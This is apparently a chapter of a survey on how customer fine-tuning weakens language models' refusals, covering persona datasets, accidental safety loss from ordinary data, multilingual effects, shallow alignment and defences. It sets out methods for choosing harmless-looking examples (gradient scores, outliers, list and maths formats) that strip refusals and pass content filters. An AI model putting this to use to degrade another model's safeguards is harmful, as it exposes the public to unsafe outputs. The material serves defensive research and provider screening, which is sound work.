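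Egler and colleagues' auditing agent described the persona as "absolutely obedient" and noted that the examples taught the model not to judge its instructions. To check its suspicion, the agent ran the comparison of system prompts described above, and it rated the model 9 out of 10 for risk. A provider can act much more confidently on this kind of evidence than on a suspicious-looking file.

The confirmation matters because many honest customers also want a persona. A shop may give its assistant a new name, a cheerful manner and orders to follow the shop's instructions. A screening prompt that looks for changed identities could easily flag the shop's training file, and neither study measures how often this would happen. Questioning the model settles most such cases, because if the shop assistant still refuses harmful requests under its own system prompt, the fine-tuning has not removed the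 safety behavior the provider needs to protect.

### Personas learned from harmless facts

An obedient persona is easy to name because the data describes it, but later work found that a model can also take on a persona that no example mentions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested a dataset that Betley and others built in 2025 for a paper on "weird generalization". It mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match details of Adolf Hitler's biography but never identify him. All 90 questions ask for the same unusual answer format.

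After training on this file, GPT-4.1 called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally in ordinary conversations. When a request asked for the unusual format, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked its name. In that format, it also gave misaligned answers to 11% of a set of open questions that researchers use to test for emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training data to unrelated subjects. A plausible explanation is that the model already knew Hitler's biography, so answering as him made all ninety training answers more likely at once, and his opinions came with the biography.

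The obedient persona suggests that a provider could ask what the examples teach and then question the model in the same terms, but only part of that approach carries over to the ninety biographical facts. A reviewer who sees one fact at a time has nothing to find, since any of them could be true of countless people, and GPT-4.1-mini's screening prompt would probably pass all ninety. An audit of the whole dataset has a better chance, because the shared format makes the examples easy to group, and a capable model that read them together might well guess whose life they describe. This remains a guess, since Dubiński and colleagues studied ways to prevent the behaviour rather than to detect the data.

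Questioning the fine-tuned model still works here if the provider uses the formats in the upload as well as the system prompts. A plain post-training test would find nothing, because the model showed no unusual behaviour without the cue. But at a rate of 31% per question, asking the model its name ten times in the unusual format would expose the persona about 98% of the time (1 − 0.69¹⁰). Asking takes little effort, but a safety test made up entirely of harmful requests would not include the question.

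The remedy of adding safety examples carries over least to a model that answers as Hitler. Safety examples directly contradict an obedient persona, but a Hitler persona can do harm in reply to an innocent question that calls for no refusal. The 3,000 ordinary examples, 33 for each biographical fact, did not remove the persona either. Dubiński and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt during training to explain away the odd behaviour, here as role-play. In nine of ten runs, this largely suppressed the persona when the model had no system prompt. When they restored the training prompt, the model identified itself as Hitler nearly every time. Some loosely similar prompts also brought the persona back, as did some with the opposite meaning, although a differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better. A provider that relied on this method could end up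 with a model that passes more tests but still has the persona.

Another approach is to make the original model harder to shift. A model can also adopt a persona when harmless biographical facts appear in its prompt instead of its training data. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 such facts in the prompt and trained Gemma-3-27B to answer as it would have without them. With two of their four methods, training with facts about Hitler alone stopped the model from adopting any of 44 personas, 43 of which were not in that training. One of these two methods also made the model's behaviour worse with benign personas. The experiment tested only facts in a prompt, and the resistance may not survive if a customer trains the same facts into the weights.

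The lesson is even harder to apply when the data doesn't describe a person. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers that were factually defensible and passed moderation. The model's answers on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste then shifted in the same political direction. Plausible business data, such as workplace policies, had a similar effect. The shift persisted when half the training examples were generic, and it is still unclear whether a single hidden identity causes it. A reviewer could see that the economics answers lean one way and still have no reason to expect different answers about prison sentences. To detect the shift, the provider would have to test the model on subjects outside the uploaded data, both before and after training,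 and compare the answers.

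## Ordinary data that weakens refusals by accident

Most customers upload ordinary task data that isn't meant to teach a persona or a political slant, or to weaken safety. Fine-tuning on this data can still make the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

### The first measurements

Qi and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 with three public datasets: Alpaca, the similar Dolly, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions and answers about images. They trained for one pass over each dataset and used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2.

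| Model | Dataset | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, used both before and after training. All five jobs made the model less safe, though none came near the 91.8% that GPT-3.5 Turbo reached after training on a hundred openly harmful examples. A partial loss is easy to overlook, since a customer who tried three harmful requests on the Alpaca-trained GPT-3.5 Turbo had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no answer of the worst kind (0.682³ ≈ 0.32).

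Refusals also weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and with every dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these subjects less thoroughly, or that the cause lies in the pretraining data. Either way, a safety test of the fine-tuned model that focused on hate and violence would understate the damage.

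### Newer models

Later work has found the same effect in newer models, but less consistently. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on equal-sized versions of Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each job five times with different random seeds, which fix chance elements such as the order of the examples. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, both models became substantially more compliant after training on either dataset. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, although harmful data did more damage.

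By contrast, the three small models that Wang and colleagues trained on a cleaned Alpaca barely changed. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) also found milder effects in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They tracked four Llama and Qwen models over five passes of training on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and science questions. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first or second pass and then rarer again. By the last pass, when accuracy on the task was usually highest, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start. Qwen-3-4B, which had started out fairly unsafe, had improved, and only Llama-3.2-1B was worse on average. Customers would probably keep the most accurate version, so a study that tests after one pass may overstate how unsafe their models end up. But in Fraser and colleagues' experiments,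 which used general instructions, further passes never reversed the loss of safety.

The only recent result here from a hosted service shows the opposite. After Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI, the model fulfilled fewer harmful requests on average than the original. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after training, and an outsider can't separate the effect of those safeguards from that of the data. When the fine-tuned model did not refuse, it sometimes behaved worse, producing threats and sexual insults that they had not seen from the original.

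### Languages the customer never tested

All of these studies tested in English. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues used Gemini to write 1,000 harmless examples, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They trained six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each language separately, which produced 357 models, including repeats and variations. The table gives the share of English SORRY-Bench requests that three of the smallest models complied with. The "gentler" setting scales down the effect of the trained changes.

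| Model | Training language | Before | After gentler training | After standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% | 44.1% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 36.8% | 72.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 44.8% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 42.1% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 43.0% | 50.5% |
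| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% | 66.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 68.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 46.0% | 36.5% |

The same thousand examples made Gemma far more compliant with harmful requests and Qwen less compliant. Qwen probably did not become safer, because it also complied with fewer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues think it was simply deteriorating.

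The larger Gemma-3-4B is more worrying for a provider, because one that tested safety only in English would have approved it. Its English test results hardly changed after English training, and it generally refused more after training in other languages. But after Portuguese training, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals in a language that doesn't appear in the uploaded data. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, trained Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic judge flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests before training and 17.9% afterwards, but detected no change in English. The Korean figure was still about 18% when the researchers replaced the Korean examples with more English and Chinese ones. A provider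 would therefore have to choose its test languages by asking which languages the finished model will serve, rather than by looking at the training file.

### How far to trust a safety score

Chance alone can change a fine-tuned model's score. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one random seed and 82% with another, after the same training on the same data. Results also varied when they tested the same fine-tuned model repeatedly, generally more than when they retested the original. One model scolded the user for asking for abuse aimed at Asian students, then wrote the abuse when the researchers sent the request again. If a provider's pass mark falls within this range, chance can determine whether the customer gets the model. This may be why the OpenAI customer mentioned earlier saw a job fail with a dataset and settings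 that had passed before.

The judge can also be systematically wrong. After training on multiple-choice questions, one of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' Qwen models tended to answer harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard classified many of those letters as unsafe. The model's lost ability to answer properly was therefore counted as a loss of safety. Even when answers were coherent, a judge that checked for refusals and one that checked for harm agreed poorly, and the choice between them could change the conclusion about whether fine-tuning had done damage.

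Nikkumbh and colleagues checked their automatic judge against people who did not know which answers came from the fine-tuned model. One of the researchers read samples of Korean answers and found no significant rise in harm. Three native speakers from outside the team found significant rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 percentage points, compared with about 14 from the judge. The judge also flagged 5.5 points more of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless requests, so its figure probably reflects in part a change of style. The loss of safety in Korean looks real, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the judge's figure. Many of the other percentages in this literature come from automatic judges that nobody has checked in this way on fine-tuned models.

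An acceptable average can also hide serious failures. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) measures how much less likely the model is, after training, to give the safe answer to each request. A limit of 0.1 on the average increase in loss would still allow the loss on one request in ten to rise by 1.0. A provider should therefore compare results for each request before and after training, and look at the worst cases as well as the mean.

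### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Qi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that refusals disappear in this way. Fraser and colleagues tested the idea by keeping the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replacing the answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B. Training that model on its own answers damaged its safety far less than training it on the original ones, and with Dolly it made the model slightly safer after one pass.

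This rules out fine-tuning by itself as the main cause. It doesn't establish forgetting as the cause, because a model has little to learn from its own answers, so any explanation would predict less damage.

The model also loses less than the word "forgetting" suggests. If the following papers are right, it still recognises harmful requests but refuses them less often. As the title of *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* states, a simple probe can still detect from the model's activations that a request is harmful, even though the model refuses less. Leong and colleagues found the same after training on an obedient persona. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* concludes from the shape of the training loss that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour into less influential parts of the model without erasing it. *When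 Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) locates the fault on the output side, in the mechanism that turns recognised harm into refusal, and argues that this explains why alignment is easy to damage and easy to restore.

### Conflict between helpfulness and refusal

The examples in Alpaca and Dolly train the model to do what the user asks. Thousands of them may teach it to comply more with harmful requests as well as harmless ones, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that Llama3-8B became more likely to comply with both. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) go further in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They describe fine-tuning for capability as inevitably compromising safety, and derive limits on how well a model can do at both.

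Several results suggest that training a model to follow ordinary instructions doesn't inevitably weaken its refusals. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2 on ORCA, another large set of instructions with answers. The attack success rate was 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000, compared with 16% for Dolly and 18.5% for Alpaca. The ORCA-trained models also scored about as well as or better than the others on general instructions. If practice in compliance were enough to weaken refusals, ORCA should have weakened them too. Kim and colleagues suspected that ORCA resembled safety data more closely than the other datasets did, but they measured so little similarity that they doubted this could fully explain the result.

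Some of Hawkins and colleagues' models became more likely to refuse after training on purely helpful answers. Across their six base models, changes in compliance were not consistently related to changes in general ability. So the content of a helpful dataset matters a good deal, and someone can exploit this by choosing examples deliberately. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites earlier work in which a hundred chosen harmless examples did several times as much damage as a hundred random ones.

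### Alignment in the first few words

The best-tested explanation concerns where in an answer the safety training takes effect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that alignment mainly changes the first few tokens. They call this shallow alignment. For a harmful request x and a harmful answer h whose first token is h₁, the probability of the whole answer is

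p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁).

Safety training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor. If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.5, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.05%. If later training happens to raise the first factor to 0.2, the probability rises to 10%, even though the model handles the rest of the answer as it did before.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Much of its safety comes from those opening words. Even in the version of Llama-2 without safety training, placing a short refusal at the start of the answer lowered the harmfulness rate from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. On harmful answers, the two versions' token probabilities differed most at the first few positions.

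Fine-tuning on ordinary data disturbs those positions. Llama-2's earlier training had made it very likely to start a reply to a normal request with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" In a dataset for writing database queries, each answer starts with the query instead. The model gives that opening a very low probability, so the first tokens contribute heavily to the training loss and cause large weight changes. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that these changes also affect the openings the model uses for refusals.

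The timing of the increase supports them. On the database task, the harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 13.6% after ten weight updates, and was only 14.9% after more than 600. For summaries of chat conversations, the rate was 22.1% after ten updates and 25.5% after more than 600.

The researchers then tried two changes to the training of Llama-2. One was a warm-up, in which updates start very small and grow over the first ten. The other was a constraint that penalizes large changes in the probabilities of the first five tokens.

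| Task | Before training | Ordinary training | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| School maths | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

Qi, Panda and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement in their experiments to the constraint. That holds for openly harmful data, where a warm-up alone did not help. On these ordinary tasks, however, the warm-up alone prevented most of the damage without reducing task performance, and for chat summaries the constraint did not help without it. Much of the accidental loss of refusals in Llama-2 seems to have come from a few overly large updates at the start of fine-tuning.

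Making the alignment deeper also helped. The researchers gave Llama-2 extra training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. After ordinary training on chat summaries, the harmfulness rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% without the extra training. The extra training also gave the model more refusals to learn from, so depth may not explain the whole improvement. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) confirms that depth depends on the training method. Between the 20th and 100th positions, models trained on examples in a staged order suppressed unsafe words almost three times as strongly as models given standard training.

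Shallow alignment is most useful for explaining why the damage comes so early. It is less useful for explaining why refusals weaken in Korean but not in English, or why one set of helpful answers does harm and another doesn't. Some damage also isn't shallow. Leong and colleagues trained models on harmful or obedient-persona data, and these models often produced harmful content even after the researchers had written the start of a refusal for them.

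### Poor training settings

If large first steps cause much of the harm, choosing training settings carefully should prevent some of it. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that a higher learning rate (larger weight changes) and smaller batches (fewer examples averaged into each change) generally made the Alpaca result worse. Kim and colleagues argue that researchers have mistaken the effects of poor settings for an unavoidable result of fine-tuning.

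Adjusting the learning rate, batch size and number of passes cut Llama-2's attack success rate after training on Dolly from 16.0% to 4.6%, while its score on general instructions rose slightly. With Alpaca, the attack success rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the general instruction score also fell slightly. Two other models had much higher attack success rates after training on Dolly, and the adjustments cut these from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Phi-3. Another method, averaging the weights during training, brought the rate for all three models to about 3% or less.

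These figures describe direct requests. On WildJailbreak, where the harmful requests are disguised, better settings lowered Llama-2's rate only from 57.5% to 48.9% and Qwen's from 83.1% to 66.7%. Kim and colleagues don't give the rates before fine-tuning, so some of the remaining weakness may predate it. All three models also did worse on complicated harmless requests under the better settings, with Llama-2's score falling from 80.5% to 74.8%, which suggests that some of the added safety was general caution. The 4.6% figure comes from a search for stock refusal phrases, which counts an answer as safe even if it apologises and then complies.

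Hawkins and colleagues got a similar result with a gentler setting, which removed more than half of the rise in Gemma-3-1B's compliance after English training. Compliance still rose from 30.2% to 44.1%. Settings may also explain some of the differences between models. Gemma-1.1-7B barely changed on any of Qi, Panda and colleagues' three ordinary tasks, but they trained it at a quarter of the learning rate they used for Llama-2.

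How safe a model remains after fine-tuning clearly depends on the direction its weights move as well as the distance, and the direction depends on the data. A provider therefore can't rely on a limit on distance alone. Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further were generally less safe, and that random noise in the weights destroyed refusals before it destroyed general ability. But when Nikkumbh and colleagues changed Tiny Aya's weights at random, by as much as fine-tuning had changed them, they detected no rise in harmful Korean answers. The noise that removed refusals in Kim and colleagues' experiment was probably a much larger disturbance than fine-tuning. In five of the six base models Hawkins and colleagues studied, English training shifted the internal representation of harmful requests the most, yet often left behaviour closest to the original.

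Smaller and more gradual changes to the model are still the obvious first precaution, since they take little effort and prevent a large part of the loss of refusals, but they can't guarantee a safe model.

### What a provider can do without a culprit

When ordinary data weakens a model's refusals by accident, there is no malicious user for the provider to catch. Even a filter that recognised every harmful example would correctly pass the Alpaca dataset, because its content is harmless. Rejecting such files would mean turning away ordinary customers, so the provider has to rely on safeguards during training and tests of the resulting model.

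A hosted provider has an advantage over someone training at home because it can impose a warm-up and sensible defaults on every job and limit the settings that customers may change. Kim and colleagues needed many trial runs to find their best settings. A provider could do this search once for each base model and common type of task, so that each customer wouldn't have to repeat it.

Adding refusals to the data worked fairly well against the obedient persona but did less here. Qi and colleagues mixed 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively. Quadrupling the number of refusals made no clear difference, and the rate stayed at about four times its original 5.5%. The model had learned to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the researchers doubted that imitating a few more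 refusals could fully replace that training.

Refusals in the model's own words may work better. Nikkumbh and colleagues added five copies each of 47 of Tiny Aya's own refusals to its 1,800 training examples. This reduced the Korean rise more than SafeGrad, a method that adjusts each weight change to avoid conflict with safety examples. But the model also refused more harmless requests, which a customer with a Korean support assistant would notice sooner than any gain in safety.

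Any of these precautions can fail for a particular model, dataset or language, so the provider still has to test each finished model. The test should cover fraud and malware as well as violence, and repeat each request several times at the randomness settings that users can choose. It should also include harmless requests, so that a broken or overcautious model doesn't pass as a safe one. Native speakers need to read at least a sample of the answers in any language where the automatic judge is unproven.

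## Harmless examples chosen or arranged to weaken refusals

Some examples in a dataset such as Alpaca weaken refusals more than others. Training on the hundred most damaging examples can make a model far less safe than training on a random hundred, although a careful reader would find nothing wrong with either set. Selected benign data consists of harmless examples picked because training on them weakens refusals more than average. A provider can screen an upload for such examples with the same calculation used to select them.

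### How training on one example affects another

Suppose that training takes one small step on a single example z. The gradient g(z) is the direction in which a change to the weights would increase the loss on z fastest. Training moves the weights θ the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

θ′ = θ − η g(z)

This step also changes the loss ℓ on any other example z′, whether or not z′ is in the training file. For a small step, the loss on z′ falls by about

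ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients component by component and adds the results. Training on z makes the answer in z′ more likely if the inner product is positive and less likely if it is negative. Two examples can affect each other strongly without sharing a subject or even a word, so a text-based filter can miss the connection.

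He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this formula to rank harmless examples. They took ten harmful requests about illegal activities and paired each with a harmful answer and with refusals. The average gradient of the harmful pairs, g_harm, and that of the refusals, g_safe, serve as anchors. Each candidate example then gets a score:

score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

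A high score means that one step of training on the example would favour harmful answers over refusals. The researchers scaled the gradients to a common magnitude, because the ranking otherwise favoured short texts. They also used only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether the model is refusing.

Real gradients have billions of components, but two components are enough to show why the score needs both anchors. In this simplified case, the harmful anchor is (0.8, 0.6) and the refusal anchor is (−0.6, 0.8), and we compare two uploaded examples.

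| Gradient of the upload | Inner product with harmful anchor | Inner product with refusal anchor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Training on either upload lowers the loss on harmful answers, so a check that used only the harmful anchor would rate them almost equally dangerous. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on (1, 0) lowers the loss on harmful answers by 0.08 and raises the loss on refusals by 0.06. A step on (0, 1) lowers both losses, by 0.06 for harmful answers and 0.08 for refusals, so it strengthens refusal more than compliance.

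The second anchor mattered just as much with real data. When He and colleagues ranked examples by the harmful anchor alone, the hundred lowest-ranked examples from Alpaca did slightly more damage than the hundred highest-ranked. The ranking was clearly backwards for Dolly, where the lowest-ranked examples produced an attack success rate of 47.9% and the highest-ranked produced 4.9%.

### What a hundred chosen examples did

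For the main experiment, He and colleagues removed openly harmful entries and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, chose a hundred of the remaining examples, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on them. They then sent the model 520 harmful requests and counted the answers that GPT-3.5 scored 5, the worst score. Besides the gradient score, they tried a method that needs less compute and picks the examples whose internal representations in the model are closest to those of harmful examples. The figures are averages over five runs.

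| Training data | Attack success rate, Alpaca | Attack success rate, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by internal representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 with the highest gradient scores | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 with the lowest gradient scores | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Fine-tuning on a hundred openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the chosen Alpaca examples did about as much damage. Their apparent five-point lead means little. On a cruder measure, the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase, both files scored about 95%.

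The 71.0% came from the method that needs less compute, which would be a poor way to screen data. It ranked the school maths problems in GSM8K backwards. Fine-tuning on its top hundred gave 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for its bottom hundred. The gradient score ranked those problems correctly.

Many of the chosen examples were lists or maths. The less compute-intensive method's top picks from Alpaca were all lists. Of the gradient score's top hundred, 45 asked for a list, and when the anchors were hate speech instead of illegal activities, 32 were calculations or unit conversions. To test whether these formats caused the damage, the researchers trained on random examples of each. A hundred list examples gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and a hundred maths examples gave 56.3%. Rewriting the answers in a random selection as lists raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. A plausible reason is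 that such answers begin with a number or a bare result, which disturbs the model's usual openings as the database queries did.

A provider could hardly reject customers for uploading lists, and later studies describe the risky examples differently. Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended questions with long answers did the most damage. *Follow the Gradient* points to failed attempts to run code and to arithmetic told as a story, and tentatively suggests that direct answers are riskier than elaborate ones. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists content features as only one of several competing explanations. A human reviewer could not turn these findings into a rule, which is the main argument for measuring an example's effect on the model rather than judging its appearance.

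### Outliers

The two-anchor score depends on somebody's collection of harmful answers and refusals. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, did without one. They reasoned that an aligned model is used to safe, ordinary text, so the harmless examples it finds most unusual might push it furthest from its safe behaviour. Setting z′ equal to z in the influence formula gives each example's influence on itself:

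self-influence(z) = ⟨g(z), g(z)⟩

Self-influence is the squared length of the gradient, so it measures how strongly an example would change the weights but not in which direction. An upload with the gradient (0, 3) has a self-influence of 9, even though in the worked example it would favour refusals over harmful answers. Without a correction for length, the measure mostly picked answers of a few words, and the resulting models gave harmful but very brief replies. With the correction, a hundred outliers from Dolly gave Llama-2-7b-Chat an average harmfulness score of 3.71 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for a random hundred, 3.40 for examples chosen by the two-anchor score and 3.55 for openly harmful data.

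A measure that ignores direction does surprisingly well. The most likely explanation is that many kinds of large updates disturb refusals, which fits the earlier finding that a few overly large steps at the start of training cause much of the accidental damage. Guan and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate made their outliers less harmful.

Self-influence would probably make a bad filter because it would flag too much legitimate data. Customers pay for fine-tuning to get answers the model wouldn't give by itself, so an honest upload of database queries or legal drafting may be full of outliers. Filters that read the text miss outliers instead. Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and WildGuard each flagged more than 90 of a hundred openly harmful examples but none of the hundred outliers.

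Examples chosen with one model can also weaken others. He and colleagues used the Alpaca examples chosen with Llama-2-7b-Chat to train three other models. When the examples were chosen by internal representation, the attack success rate was 71.8% on the larger Llama-2-13B (28.8% for random examples), 57.0% on Llama-3-8B (25.9%) and 49.3% on Gemma-7B (34.2%). The success rate was more than five times that of random examples on the original model, but less than one and a half times on Gemma. Guan and colleagues' outliers also weakened Llama-2-70B and models from other families. A customer who cannot see a hosted model's weights could therefore choose examples with an open model, though neither team tested whether this works on a commercial service. Because of this transfer, a provider can also screen uploads with a small, cheap model.

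### Adding refusals, and repairing the model afterwards

Mixing safety examples into the upload reduced the harm from the outliers, and in Guan and colleagues' tests as few as five were enough to have an effect. Adding more made the model safer still when the examples were explicit refusals, but sometimes made it slightly less safe when they came from a collection of harmless answers that were mostly neutral in tone. The model apparently learns little about refusing from an answer that calmly sidesteps a harmful question.

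The same difference explains why the paper's results for Lisa seem contradictory. Lisa is a defence that alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safety data. It did not reliably remove the harm when the safety data consisted of neutral answers, and the paper counts it among the defences that fail. When an additional experiment used refusals instead, the average harmfulness score fell to between 1.01 and 1.52, depending on how training time was split, compared with 1.18 for the original model. Lisa therefore works if the provider uses refusals as the safety data, but the harmfulness score doesn't measure whether the model also began to refuse harmless requests.

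A provider can also repair a model after training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in models damaged by training on a hundred Alpaca examples, and that fifty were enough for models trained on 5,000. Most measures of general ability hardly changed, but one repaired model lost more than ten points on a reading test. Safety recovered far more than it did when Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into Alpaca. The models and tests differ, but training on the safety examples last may also have helped.

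### How good a filter the score makes

The results for the lowest-ranked examples matter most to a provider that wants to remove the dangerous part of an upload and train on the rest. They are encouraging for Alpaca, where the hundred lowest-ranked examples gave an attack success rate of 3.8%, against 13.0% for random ones. When He and colleagues varied the anchors, the rate for the lowest-ranked hundred never exceeded 11.1%, although the damage from the highest-ranked hundred varied widely. For GSM8K, the lowest-ranked problems gave 19.4% and random ones gave 41.0%, with no clear difference in how much maths the model learned.

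With Dolly, the lowest-ranked examples gave 17.5% and random ones 8.2%. Both figures varied considerably between runs, so the filter may not have made matters worse, but it did not make the data safer than a random choice. One possible reason is that the formula describes a single small step from the original weights. Fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way, so an example that looks harmless at the start may not stay harmless.

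A filter also helps little if the average example does serious damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested both rankings on Llama-3.1-8B, which fulfilled 6.2% of harmful requests before training. Training on a random hundred examples from Alpaca raised this to 76.2%. Training on the hundred ranked least similar to harmful data still raised it to 52.7%, and training on the hundred ranked lowest as outliers raised it to 66.7%. The first ranking may not be a fair test of the two-anchor score, since the paper mentions only a harmful anchor. Even so, a fall from 76% to 53% would not make the model fit for release.

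The largest test, in *Follow the Gradient*, used Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples. The researchers removed a fifth of it in several ways, trained four models on what was left, and attacked each with a program that searches for text to append to a harmful request until the model complies. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Model | Nothing removed | Random fifth removed | Two-anchor score | Language-model judge | Newer gradient filter |
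|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 46.3% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Neither the two-anchor score nor a language model that rated each example's safety helped much. The newer filter did better on all four models and largely preserved their general ability. It uses the whole answer instead of the first ten tokens and compares each example with many clusters of unsafe answers instead of one average. It also has no refusal anchor, which is puzzling because He and colleagues found that their ranking failed without one. Perhaps because it lacks this anchor, the filter removed about 40% of the examples in two collections of safety data, including some refusals. The models still became harder to attack, and nobody has explained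 why.

Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle. The newer filter processed all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. At that speed, it would screen an upload of 10,000 examples in less than a minute.

The bigger difficulty is choosing a cutoff. A rule that removes the highest-scoring fifth of each file would also remove a fifth of every honest customer's data. To accept or reject uploads by score, a provider would need a fixed threshold and a false positive rate measured on real customers' jobs, and these studies report neither. The score is better suited to choosing which examples a reviewer should read, or which jobs need extra refusal examples and a more thorough safety test, than to rejecting uploads.

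### Format, overfitting and preference pairs

The way harmless examples are arranged or trained on can also weaken refusals. According to Wang and colleagues, Kazdan and colleagues showed in 2025 that the format of harmless answers can weaken refusals even when a defence protects the start of each reply. *Attack via Overfitting* weakened them by training a model on a handful of harmless examples until it had memorised them. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless preference pairs, which mark one of two answers as better, can also weaken refusals in models as recent as GPT-4.1.

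The result on format exposes a weakness in defences that guard only an answer's opening words. Suppose a defence makes every answer to a harmful request x begin with a refusal r. The probability that the model refuses and then gives the harmful content h anyway is

p(r, then h | x) = p(r | x) × p(h | x, r)

The defence raises the first factor, the probability that an answer starts with a refusal, to almost 1. It relies on the second factor, the probability that such an answer then complies, being tiny. In an aligned model it normally is, because text that starts with a refusal seldom goes on to comply. But the model learned this pattern, and fine-tuning can change it. If the second factor rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the model fulfils about half of all harmful requests while starting almost every answer with a refusal.

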